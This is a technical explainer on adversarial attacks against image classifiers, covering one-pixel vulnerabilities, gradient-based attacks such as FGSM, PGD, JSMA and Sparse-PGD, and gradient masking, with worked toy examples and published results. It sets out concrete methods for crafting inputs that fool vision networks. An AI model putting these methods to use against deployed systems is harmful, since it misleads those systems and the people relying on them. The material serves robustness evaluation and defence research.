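Zhao and colleagues separated object from background using a segmentation program with human help, and found that 29% to 40% of the vulnerable pixels they had identified were in the background. Between 61% and 67% of the vulnerable images had at least one vulnerable pixel there. Images of planes, birds and ships, which often have plain sky or sea behind them, were especially likely to have one. A search that skipped the background to save time would therefore miss many vulnerable pixels.

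A map of vulnerable pixels also applies mainly to the network that produced it. Any two of the three networks shared 5% to 8% of their vulnerable pixels, and all three shared 1.2%. Zhao and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on adversarial inputs with small changes to every pixel, which reduced the share of images vulnerable to a single pixel from 28.4% to 14.0% with one training method and to 9.7% with another.

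Larger images have proportionally fewer vulnerable pixels. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the evolutionary search found vulnerable pixels in 11.7% of images on AlexNet and 10.7% on ResNet50. Vulnerable images had an average of 28.5 such pixels on AlexNet and 21.6 on ResNet50, or roughly one location in 2,000, although a complete search might find more. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the location-by-location scan at this size because it would have taken more than two million queries per image. Roith and colleagues note that the loss has little structure as the pixel's position and colour vary, so a search has little information to guide it.

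The evidence from complete searches is narrow. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies from 2017 to early 2026 and lists only two that used exhaustive search, *AESOP* and the line experiment by Kügler and colleagues. Both tested convolutional networks, one on grey digits and the other on black-and-white lines. The review found virtually no standardised measurements of any kind of one-pixel attack on vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. Morshed and colleagues warn against reading this gap as a sign that transformers are either safer or more vulnerable. The clustering results may not carry over to transformers, because a typical vision transformer gives each position within a patch its own weights, so moving a change by one pixel can alter its effect from the first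 layer on.

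## Why can one gradient stand in for thousands of trials?

Exhaustive search must change each pixel location and rerun the network to measure the effect. A white-box method can instead compute the gradient with respect to every pixel value at once and use it to predict which changes will fool the network.

### From the margin back to the pixels

Backpropagation computes the gradient. It is best known as the way to work out how to adjust a network's weights during training. Someone searching for adversarial inputs keeps the weights fixed and extends the same calculation back to the pixels.

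Suppose a toy network takes two grey pixels, a and b, as input and has two units. The first unit computes the sum 2a + b, and the second computes a − 4b. Each unit outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The margin is 0.5 times the first output, plus 4 times the second, minus 0.6. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the sums are 1.4 and −0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0, and the margin is 0.1.

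That was the forward pass. The backward pass starts at the margin and works towards the pixels:

1. The margin changes at a rate of 0.5 with the first unit's output and 4 with the second's.
2. The first unit is on, so the margin also changes at a rate of 0.5 with its sum. The second unit is off, so a tiny change in its sum has no effect, and the rate is 0.
3. Pixel a enters the two sums with weights 2 and 1, so its gradient is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1. Pixel b enters them with weights 1 and −4, so its gradient is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × (−4) = 0.5.

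Raising a from 0.6 to 0.61 should therefore raise the margin by 0.01, and running the network again confirms this. A real network repeats these operations layer by layer, over millions of weights.

The backward pass uses each connection once, in the opposite direction, so it takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or a small multiple of it. A larger image makes both passes longer but leaves their ratio much the same. One backward pass is enough because there is a single output, the margin. Separate gradients for ten class scores would take ten backward passes.

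According to *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), Phil Wolfe observed in 1982 that this ratio has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, a result now called the cheap gradient principle. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the function itself, and typically two to three times, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it often takes four to five times. The three units counted here for a forward and a backward pass fall within the typical range. Three may be too many, since a searcher can skip computing gradients for the weights.

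Backpropagation needs more memory than a forward pass because the program must store the intermediate results or recompute them. A GPU can therefore process fewer images at once than in an exhaustive search, which needs only forward passes.

### Probing each value up and down

A black-box searcher can't run the network backwards but can estimate the gradient by experiment. For channel value i, the searcher raises the value by a small step h, lowers it by the same step, and compares the two results:

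gradient of value i ≈ (f(x + h at i) − f(x − h at i)) / 2h,

where f is the margin or a loss. This takes two queries per channel value, or 6,144 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 one. Probing in one direction only, and comparing each result with the original image, nearly halves the number but is less accurate. Neither version is exact. As *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, a very small step increases rounding error, while a large one makes the approximation worse.

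| Method | Units, 32 × 32 colour | Units, 224 × 224 colour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward pass | 3 | 3 | All slopes, exact up to rounding |
| Probing up only | 3,073 | 150,529 | All slopes, estimated |
| Probing up and down | 6,144 | 301,056 | All slopes, estimated |
| Single-pixel corner search | 8,192 | 401,408 | The true outcome of every corner trial |

Full probing saves few queries in a search for a single-pixel change. It takes six queries per location, while trying all eight corner values takes eight and gives real outcomes instead of slopes. Slopes are more useful when many pixels may change at once, because one set of estimates can guide all the changes.

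Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this kind of probing to turn Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's white-box attack into a black-box one. The attack looks for a small overall change spread across the image, so it doesn't limit how many pixels can change. Chen and colleagues' program picked 128 channel values at random, probed each one up and down, and changed all 128 before picking another 128, which avoided estimating the whole gradient before each move. They argued that rough estimates would do, since some attacks use only the sign of each slope.

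On CIFAR-10, ZOO and the white-box attack it adapts both succeeded on every image when any wrong label counted as success. ZOO took an average of 3.43 minutes per image, while the white-box attack took 0.20 minutes. ZOO uses 256,000 queries in 1,000 rounds, whereas the white-box attack uses 3,000 units in 1,000 steps and updates every value at every step.

The difference mattered more on ImageNet, where the network took 299 × 299 images and a single full gradient estimate would have needed 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues searched for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern and enlarged it to cover the image. With up to 384,000 queries per image, they succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large. In one deliberately hard case, Chen and colleagues tried to make the network label a bagel as a grand piano. They first succeeded in round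 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### How much can one pixel lower the margin?

A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, but a pixel budget allows a large one. To compare pixels, the searcher has to combine each pixel's gradient with how far its value can still move.

Suppose a channel has value x, between 0 and 1, and the margin has gradient g with respect to it. If the gradient stayed constant, changing the value by v would change the margin by g × v. When g is positive, the searcher lowers the margin most by taking the value down to 0, a distance of x. When g is negative, the best choice is to take it up to 1, a distance of 1 − x. This distance is the value's room to move. The predicted drop for the whole pixel is the sum over its channels:

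score = sum of |g| × room.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls this the "add score" and uses it to choose pixels. The room each value has to change matters in other attacks too. For changes spread over many values, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) uses a formula that stops each value at the end of its range, however large its gradient.

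The signs of a colour pixel's three gradients also determine which of the eight corner colours is best. If a pixel has red at 0.8, green at 0.3 and blue at 0.5, with gradients of 1, −2 and 0.4, then red and blue should go to 0 and green to 1, which makes the pixel pure green. The score is 0.8 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.4.

The next table shows the score applied to an image of four grey pixels, whose margin is 0.7 and changes exactly linearly with the pixel values. The last two columns show what a corner search would find.

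| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Best change | Room | Score | Margin if black | Margin if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Black | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Black | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | White | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | Black | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

Whitening the third pixel lowers the margin to −0.3, so the network misclassifies the image. The fourth pixel has the largest gradient, but it is already almost black, so blackening it lowers the margin by only 0.3. A search that ranked pixels by gradient alone would choose the fourth pixel and fail to cause a misclassification.

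Computing all four scores takes 3 units of compute, compared with 8 for the corner trials. A forward pass to confirm the result brings the total to 4. That total stays at 4 for larger images, while the corner trials take 8,192 units on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 image.

When the margin is linear, the searcher can also use the scores to prove that no single-pixel change works. If the margin in the example were 1.2 instead of 0.7, the best pixel could lower it only to 0.2, whatever shade the searcher chose. With more than two classes, changing a pixel can change which wrong class scores highest, so the searcher has to compare the correct class with each of the others. For a linear classifier with ten classes, that takes one forward pass and nine backward passes, or 19 units, and the proof covers every colour, not just the corners.

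Deep networks are not linear, and the toy network with two pixels shows what can go wrong. Its scores are 0.6 for pixel a and 0.1 for pixel b. Blackening a should lower the margin from 0.1 to −0.5, and it does. Blackening b should lower the margin to 0, but raises it to 2.4. This is because it switches on the second unit, which was off when the program computed the gradient and so did not affect it.

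A searcher should test a promising pixel before relying on its score, as how often the predictions hold varies greatly between networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* argues that the gradient is a better guide to a pixel's colour than to its location. Picking a colour requires only the signs of three numbers, while picking a location requires ranking all the pixels by scores that each have their own error.

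### Small changes to every pixel

The gradient saves far more when every value may move by up to ε. Of the 2³⁰⁷² patterns of +ε and −ε on a CIFAR-10 image, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues selects one with a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L).

Here L is the loss, a measure of error that rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction that should increase the loss.

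In a linear model, the effects of changing separate input values add up. Changing one value by up to ε has an effect of at most ε × |g|, where g is the gradient for that value. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign reaches all of these maximums at once, so no other allowed change has a larger effect. A random pattern of signs is much weaker because most of its effects cancel. If all 3,072 gradients were the same size, the sign step would have about 55 times the typical effect of a random pattern.

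In the four-pixel image, moving every pixel by 0.1 in its best direction lowers the margin by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 2 + 3) = 0.65, which leaves 0.05. The fourth pixel now contributes the most because every pixel moves the same distance and its gradient is the largest. With a limit of 0.12, the fourth pixel can still move only 0.1 before it reaches the end of its range, but the other three move the full 0.12 and the margin falls to −0.02.

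Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the sign step is exactly optimal. With ε = 0.25, the step raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% and made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

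Later measurements cast doubt on that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided straight paths away from an image into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear. Paths in the direction of the sign step crossed more of these pieces than paths in random directions. The sign step can evidently succeed even when the network is not linear along its path, but then it isn't guaranteed to.

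### Why repeated steps help

If the slope changes along the way, it makes sense to take a small step and compute the gradient again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. Its rule is

x(t + 1) = clip(x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t)))),

where x(t) is the image after t steps and α is the step size. After each step, the program clips every value that has moved too far, so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, used 20 steps of ε/4, which cost 60 units.

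The toy network shows the benefit. Both its gradients are positive, so the sign step lowers both pixels. The table compares one full step of ε = 0.2 with three steps of 0.05.

| Image | a | b | Second unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | Off | 0.100 |
| After one full step | 0.40 | 0.00 | On | 1.400 |
| After small step 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | Off | 0.025 |
| After small step 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | On | 0.350 |
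| After small step 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Off | −0.075 |

The full step makes the network more confident in the correct label. The second small step also switches on the second unit and raises the margin, but the next gradient includes that unit's effect. The program then raises b instead of lowering it, and the network misclassifies the image.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, split the outcome of an attack into parts that separate these effects:

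final margin = original margin − predicted drop + shortfall of the single step − further gain from repeated steps.

In the toy example, the margin starts at 0.1, and the first-order prediction is that the full step lowers it by 0.3. The full step actually raises it by 1.3, which is 1.6 more than predicted. The small steps end 1.475 lower than the full step, so their final margin is 0.1 − 0.3 + 1.6 − 1.475 = −0.075.

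They measured these quantities on 42 pretrained image networks, mainly with a limit on the overall size of the change rather than on each value. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost two percentage points. The share of images still classified correctly after 10 steps did not predict which networks would lose the most by 200, but the gain from repeated steps did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A network whose margin falls well below the single-step result within 10 steps is likely to lose more accuracy with further steps.

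### Does the starting point matter?

PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, and different starts can lead to different adversarial inputs. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the final points were about as far apart as random points within the limit. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher losses might exist.

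Two inputs with similar losses can still get different labels, one right and one wrong. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network kept 57.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack without restarts. Marius Mosbach attacked the same network with 1,000 random restarts of 100 steps each and reduced its accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. Run in full, his attack takes 300,000 units per image, about 37 times as many as a single-pixel corner search. Similarly, Durgule found that average losses rose in much the same way on two small, adversarially trained networks that classified pictures of clothing, although their robust accuracies differed substantially.

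Random starts may also be less varied than they appear. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites evidence that different starting images can produce almost identical network outputs. If they do, many restarts repeat nearly the same search, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the attack has found the worst case.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two other weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of a commonly used loss can vanish when the network is very confident. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. They combined two forms of Auto-PGD with two different attacks to make AutoAttack. On more than 50 published networks, AutoAttack almost always found a lower robust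 accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of the networks.

AutoAttack is still the usual standard, but Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that plain PGD on ImageNet typically comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy measured by a full ensemble of attacks. On an undefended network, half the images needed no more than three steps, or 9 units. On images that resist, fixed-size steps often return to an earlier point and then repeat the same path forever. Stopping at the first repeat gives exactly the same result with up to 96% less computation.

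An attack's success also depends on how well its software is written. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks, allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes, and scored them by how close they came to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so a model's high robust accuracy may only reflect a poorly implemented attack.

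Researchers still use restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts raised PGD's success rates but didn't change which of the compared designs was more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues used a program to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes among several attacks according to how much each improved the result. For small changes to every pixel, the program assigned 8,700 of the passes to restarts. The 12,000 passes amount to about 18,000 units, enough for more than two complete corner searches of a CIFAR-10 image.

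Scionis and colleagues also criticise testing at a single value of ε, because the ranking of two networks can reverse at a larger value. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against the size of the change, and note that AutoAttack has no test for changes to only a few input values. PGD's clipping step keeps each change small but doesn't limit how many pixels change, so its sparse variants must also select which pixels to change.

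## How do gradient methods choose which few pixels to change?

An attack with a pixel budget has to choose up to k locations and a new colour for each. The gradient helps somewhat with the colours, because they can change gradually. Locations are harder, because a pixel is either changed or unchanged. When one pixel's colour starts to change, the count of changed pixels jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, however much the colour changes. The slope of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to work out which pixels to leave alone. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes identifying the influential pixels as NP-hard, which means that no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

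Gradients can also be less reliable for large changes. If each value may move by at most 8/255, a gradient estimate of the margin only has to hold over about 3% of the value's range. If only the number of changed pixels is limited, a value may cross the whole range, about 32 times as far, and the slope can change along the way.

### Ranking pixels by their effect on the scores

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted attack, meaning it aims for one particular wrong label, and it builds up a set of changed pixels step by step. For each pixel, it calculates a, the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and b, the combined rate for all the other classes. Serban, Poll and Visser explain in *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation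 of the Phenomenon* (2018) that the attack rejects a pixel if a is negative or b is positive. Otherwise the pixel's saliency is a × |b|.

Suppose that brightening pixel p raises the target's score at a rate of 2 and lowers the others at a combined rate of 1. Its saliency is 2. Pixel q raises the target's score at a rate of 3 but also raises the others at a rate of 0.5, so the attack rejects it. If both pixels change together, a is 5 and b is −0.5, and the saliency is 2.5, which is better than p alone. The attack therefore ranks pairs:

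1. Calculate a and b for every pixel.
2. Find the pair with the highest joint saliency.
3. Set both pixels to the end of their range.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target label or too many pixels have changed.

On MNIST digits, JSMA succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. It searches over pairs of pixels, which takes a lot of computation on large images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated that each step on a 299 × 299 colour image would take 2³⁶ operations, about 69 billion, and counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet photograph. They also found that its success rate fell sharply if it didn't search over pairs.

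### Changing everything, then pruning

Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction. Their sparse attack starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it one pixel at a time:

1. Find a small overall change that produces the target label, using only the pixels still available.
2. Compute the gradient at the resulting adversarial input.
3. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the amount it changed, which estimates its contribution to the success.
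4. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
5. Repeat from the latest solution until step 1 fails, then keep the last success.

The multiplication in step 3 reduces the number of changed pixels. When they froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the final images had 1.5 times as many. The gradient may also be better suited to this method, which removes changes, than to JSMA, which adds them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the gradient often ranks changed pixels for removal more reliably than unchanged pixels for addition.

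With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the attack always succeeded and changed an average of 16 pixels, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. It also worked on ImageNet, where it changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels for a random target and 48 when any wrong label counted as success. The attack can still miss the smallest set of pixels because it never unfreezes a pixel. It may freeze one that seems to contribute little while hundreds of others are changing, even though changing that pixel alone might have been enough.

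### Treating the boundary as flat

SparseFool, from 2019, minimises the total amount of change, summed over all the values, instead of the number of changes. It builds on DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear, steps to where the boundary between two classes would then be, and repeats because the real boundary is curved. If the boundary is flat, the smallest total change that reaches it is to the value with the steepest slope. If that value reaches the end of its range, the program changes the value with the next steepest slope. This usually leaves most values unchanged.

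Minimising the total change can still give a different solution from minimising the number of changed pixels. The four-pixel image in the previous section had a margin of 0.7. Its fourth pixel had the steepest slope, 3, but could move only 0.1. Its third pixel had a slope of magnitude 2 and could move 0.5. Moving the fourth pixel by 0.1 and the third by 0.2 brings the margin to zero with a total change of 0.3, while moving only the third pixel takes a change of 0.35. A method that minimises the total therefore changes two pixels, even though changing one would be enough.

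Croce and Hein compared the three gradient methods with their own method, CornerSearch, which starts by trying every pixel location. They used 1,000 test images from each collection and networks of the same design.

| Method | Success on MNIST | Median pixels changed | Success on CIFAR-10 | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
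| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch needed at most two pixels for half the images, while the best gradient method needed 11. The gradient methods found adversarial inputs reliably, but changed far more pixels than necessary. The software and the network also affect pixel counts. For example, 44 pixels on MNIST is much worse than the 16 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the harder, targeted version of the task.

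### Keeping the k largest changes

JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack and SparseFool all search for an adversarial input with few changed pixels and return the number of pixels changed. If an attack needed 12 pixels for an image, that image counts as broken for every budget of 12 or more, so one run gives the robust accuracy at all budgets. But the image counts as unbroken at a budget of 10, even if some other set of 10 pixels would have worked.

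Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to a fixed budget. Their PGD₀ takes k as given and tries to raise the loss as far as it can with k pixels:

z = x(t) + η × ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₁

x(t + 1) = P(z).

Here η is the step size and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The first line changes the colour of every pixel. The projection P then clips the values to the valid range, keeps the k changed pixels that bring the image closest to z, and resets the others to their original colours.

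When attacks could change up to ten pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 57.0% of images correctly under SparseFool, 7.0% under PGD₀ and 2.2% under CornerSearch. PGD₀ has to run again for each pixel limit, but ten random starts of 20 steps take only 600 forward-pass units, compared with 8,192 for a single-pixel corner search.

The projection can trap the search even when the margin is exactly linear. Take the four-pixel image again, with a budget of one pixel and η = 0.5. The absolute gradients add up to 6.5, so the step moves the fourth pixel by 0.5 × 3/6.5 = 0.23 towards black and the third by 0.15 towards white. The projection keeps the fourth pixel, which turns fully black, and returns the third to its original shade. The margin falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The projection resets the third pixel in the same way on every later step, so the search never whitens it fully, which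 would bring the margin to −0.3. With η = 1, the search picks the third pixel on the first step and succeeds on the second. Zhong and Liu describe PGD₀ as very likely to get stuck in this sort of local optimum.

### A smooth substitute for the pixel count

Another way round the jump in the count is to replace it with a curve that rises quickly but smoothly. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

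count ≈ sum of δ² / (δ² + σ),

where δ is the change to one channel value and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The curve is more than 1,000 times steeper at 0.02 than at 0.5, so minimising it pulls small changes back towards zero and hardly affects large ones.

The program minimises a loss plus this count divided by the number of values in the image. While the network gives the correct label, the loss is the margin plus 1. Once the network misclassifies the image, the loss is zero and only the count matters. Each step goes as follows:

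1. Compute the gradient of the loss and the smooth count together, and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step that lowers the total, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold to exactly zero.
4. If the network now misclassifies the image, save the result if it has the fewest changes so far and raise the threshold slightly. Otherwise lower the threshold.

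The threshold starts at 0.3, and the step size shrinks during the search. Step 3 is essential because, when Cinà and colleagues tested the parts separately, the program using only the smooth count changed every value in the image slightly.

With 1,000 steps on a standard ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of five channel values and took 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competing attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and works back towards the original, changed seven values and took 232 seconds. When Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it met a fixed budget, it beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons.

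Those budgets counted channel values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted whole pixels and gave every attack ten times as many steps. σ-zero fell well behind, failing on 19% to 37% of images on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The paper attributes this to σ-zero making its changes sparse only after following the gradient of a dense change, and to its aiming for few changes rather than for success within the budget.

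### Learning the locations and the colours together

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD keeps the two choices separate. It writes the change as δ = p × m, where p holds a proposed change for every pixel in the image and m is a mask, with 1 at the k selected locations and 0 elsewhere. Behind the mask is a continuous score for each location, which the gradient can adjust:

1. Apply the proposed changes at the k selected locations, run the network and compute the gradient.
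2. Move the proposed colours one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in ordinary PGD.
3. Adjust each location's score according to its gradient multiplied by its proposed change.
4. Select the k locations with the highest scores.
5. If the selection has stayed the same for three steps without success, replace the scores with random ones.

The product in step 3 predicts how much the loss would rise if the pixel were switched on in its proposed colour, much like the add score in the previous section. The location scores carry over from one step to the next, so a pixel outside the mask can catch up with the others over several steps and enter it. In the four-pixel image, once the proposals are white for the third pixel and black for the fourth, the products are 1.0 and 0.3. The third pixel's score should therefore overtake the fourth's, so the method does not get stuck where PGD₀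 does.

Step 2 has two versions. One updates the proposed colours only at the k selected locations, where the gradient describes pixels that are being changed. The other updates the colours everywhere, so that unselected pixels have useful colours if they are selected later. Zhong and Liu found that each version succeeded on some images where the other failed, and they recommend running both.

When allowed to change 20 pixels per image, both versions of Sparse-PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.9% to 0.0%, while SparseFool reduced it to 17.5%. On a network with adversarial training, attacking 1,000 images took 42 to 45 minutes with Sparse-PGD, 604 minutes with CornerSearch and 750 minutes with PGD₀. PGD₀ ran for many more steps here than in Croce and Hein's tests.

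Pixels selected this way often don't work on other networks. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD₀, Sparse-PGD, SparseFool and a related greedy method on ImageNet, changing 10% to 13% of the pixels. All four succeeded on almost every image against the network whose gradients they used. On five other convolutional networks, the same images had an average success rate of at most 20%.

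### A pixel where the gradient points the wrong way

Every method so far uses slopes to decide what to change, and a single pixel is enough to show how that can fail. Suppose that the margin depends on one grey pixel's value v according to

margin = 0.5 + 0.2v − 3 × max(0, v − 0.6),

and that v is now 0.3. The last term represents a unit that is off until v reaches 0.6, so, as in the toy network of the previous section, it has no effect on the gradient, which is 0.2. Lowering v should therefore lower the margin, and raising it to 1 should lift the margin to 0.7.

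| Value of v | Margin predicted from v = 0.3 | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

Following the gradient moves v down to 0, where the margin is still 0.5, and the search stops there. Smaller steps don't help, because the slope is 0.2 all the way down. But the network misclassifies the image for every v above about 0.82. Trying both extremes finds a misclassification in two forward passes, while computing the gradient and testing the value it points to takes the equivalent of four and doesn't find one.

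Random starts partly solve this problem. A random start has a 40% chance of putting v above 0.6, where the slope is −2.8 and leads upwards to the adversarial values. The chance of success falls as more pixels have to change together. If the network erred only when five such pixels were all above 0.6, a random start would put all five there about 1% of the time. Trying both extremes at those five pixels would take 32 trials, provided that the searcher knew which five to test.

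### Gradient masking

Researchers call this condition gradient masking, meaning that the gradients are useless or misleading even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. In the example, the gradient is misleading. Without the 0.2v term, the gradient would be zero at v = 0.3 and give no direction for the search, but setting v to 1 would still cause an error.

Masking can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The best-known case was defensive distillation, from 2015, which trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's class probabilities. During training, the program divides the scores by a "temperature", such as 100, before converting them into probabilities. It skips this division when the network is in use. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

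Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent success to rounding. To compensate for the division, the second network learns scores about 100 times larger. Probabilities depend exponentially on the gaps between scores. In a two-class problem, a gap of 3 gives the runner-up a probability of about 5%, while a gap of 300 gives it about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the probabilities also rounds to zero, so attacks that follow it cannot make progress. But multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it removes no adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image. On MNIST with random targets, it needed to change 19 pixels on average for the distilled network and 16 for the ordinary one.

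Rounding is easy to fix once noticed. Masking under a pixel budget is harder to fix because it can come from the shape of the network's response, as in the example. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained against small changes to every pixel, allowing 15 pixels to change. The network correctly classified 96.0% of images under SparseFool, 60.0% under PGD₀ and none under CornerSearch.

Zhong and Liu found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. Their tests included Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. The table shows robust accuracy, and the Sparse-PGD result is from the better of its two versions.

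| Training of the network | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against changes of small overall size | 90.6% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| Against PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

The third network appears to withstand 20-pixel changes on 61.1% of images when tested only with PGD₀, the attack it was trained against, but the true figure is at most 4.9%. Adversarial training rewards a network whenever the attack fails, which can happen because the adversarial inputs are gone or because the gradients no longer lead to them. Both seem to have happened with the network trained against Sparse-PGD. It resists random search far better than the others, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measured a correlation of −0.29 between the effect its gradients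 predicted for adding a pixel and the true effect, so pixels that looked more promising tended to be worse.

Zhong and Liu blame the pixel budget for part of the problem. After each step, the attack has to return to an image with only k changed pixels, which can move the image in a very different direction from the gradient.

Someone with white-box access can also use a black-box method, which ignores the gradient. If the black-box method does better, the gradient attack must have missed adversarial inputs. Gradient-free attacks are therefore a useful check on claims of robustness, and are now a standard part of testing. Zhong and Liu's combined test, Sparse-AutoAttack, runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. Later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that survives all three takes 70,000 units of computation. On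 the network trained against Sparse-PGD, the combined test left 36.2% of images unbroken, the same as Sparse-RS alone.

### Do defences against gradient attacks stop single-pixel changes?

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trains networks with an added penalty that is smallest when the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the image, and applies the same idea to the network's first few layers. If the gradient and the image were exactly aligned, a small change at right angles to the image would have no first-order effect on the loss.

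On CIFAR-10, the DeepDefense network kept 77.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 53.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Under a targeted form of Auto-PGD, it kept 19.4%, compared with 28.0% for adversarial training. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, in which a large advantage against a one-step attack disappears against a stronger one. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile, because an undefended network kept 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0.1% under Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, so the settings must have differed.

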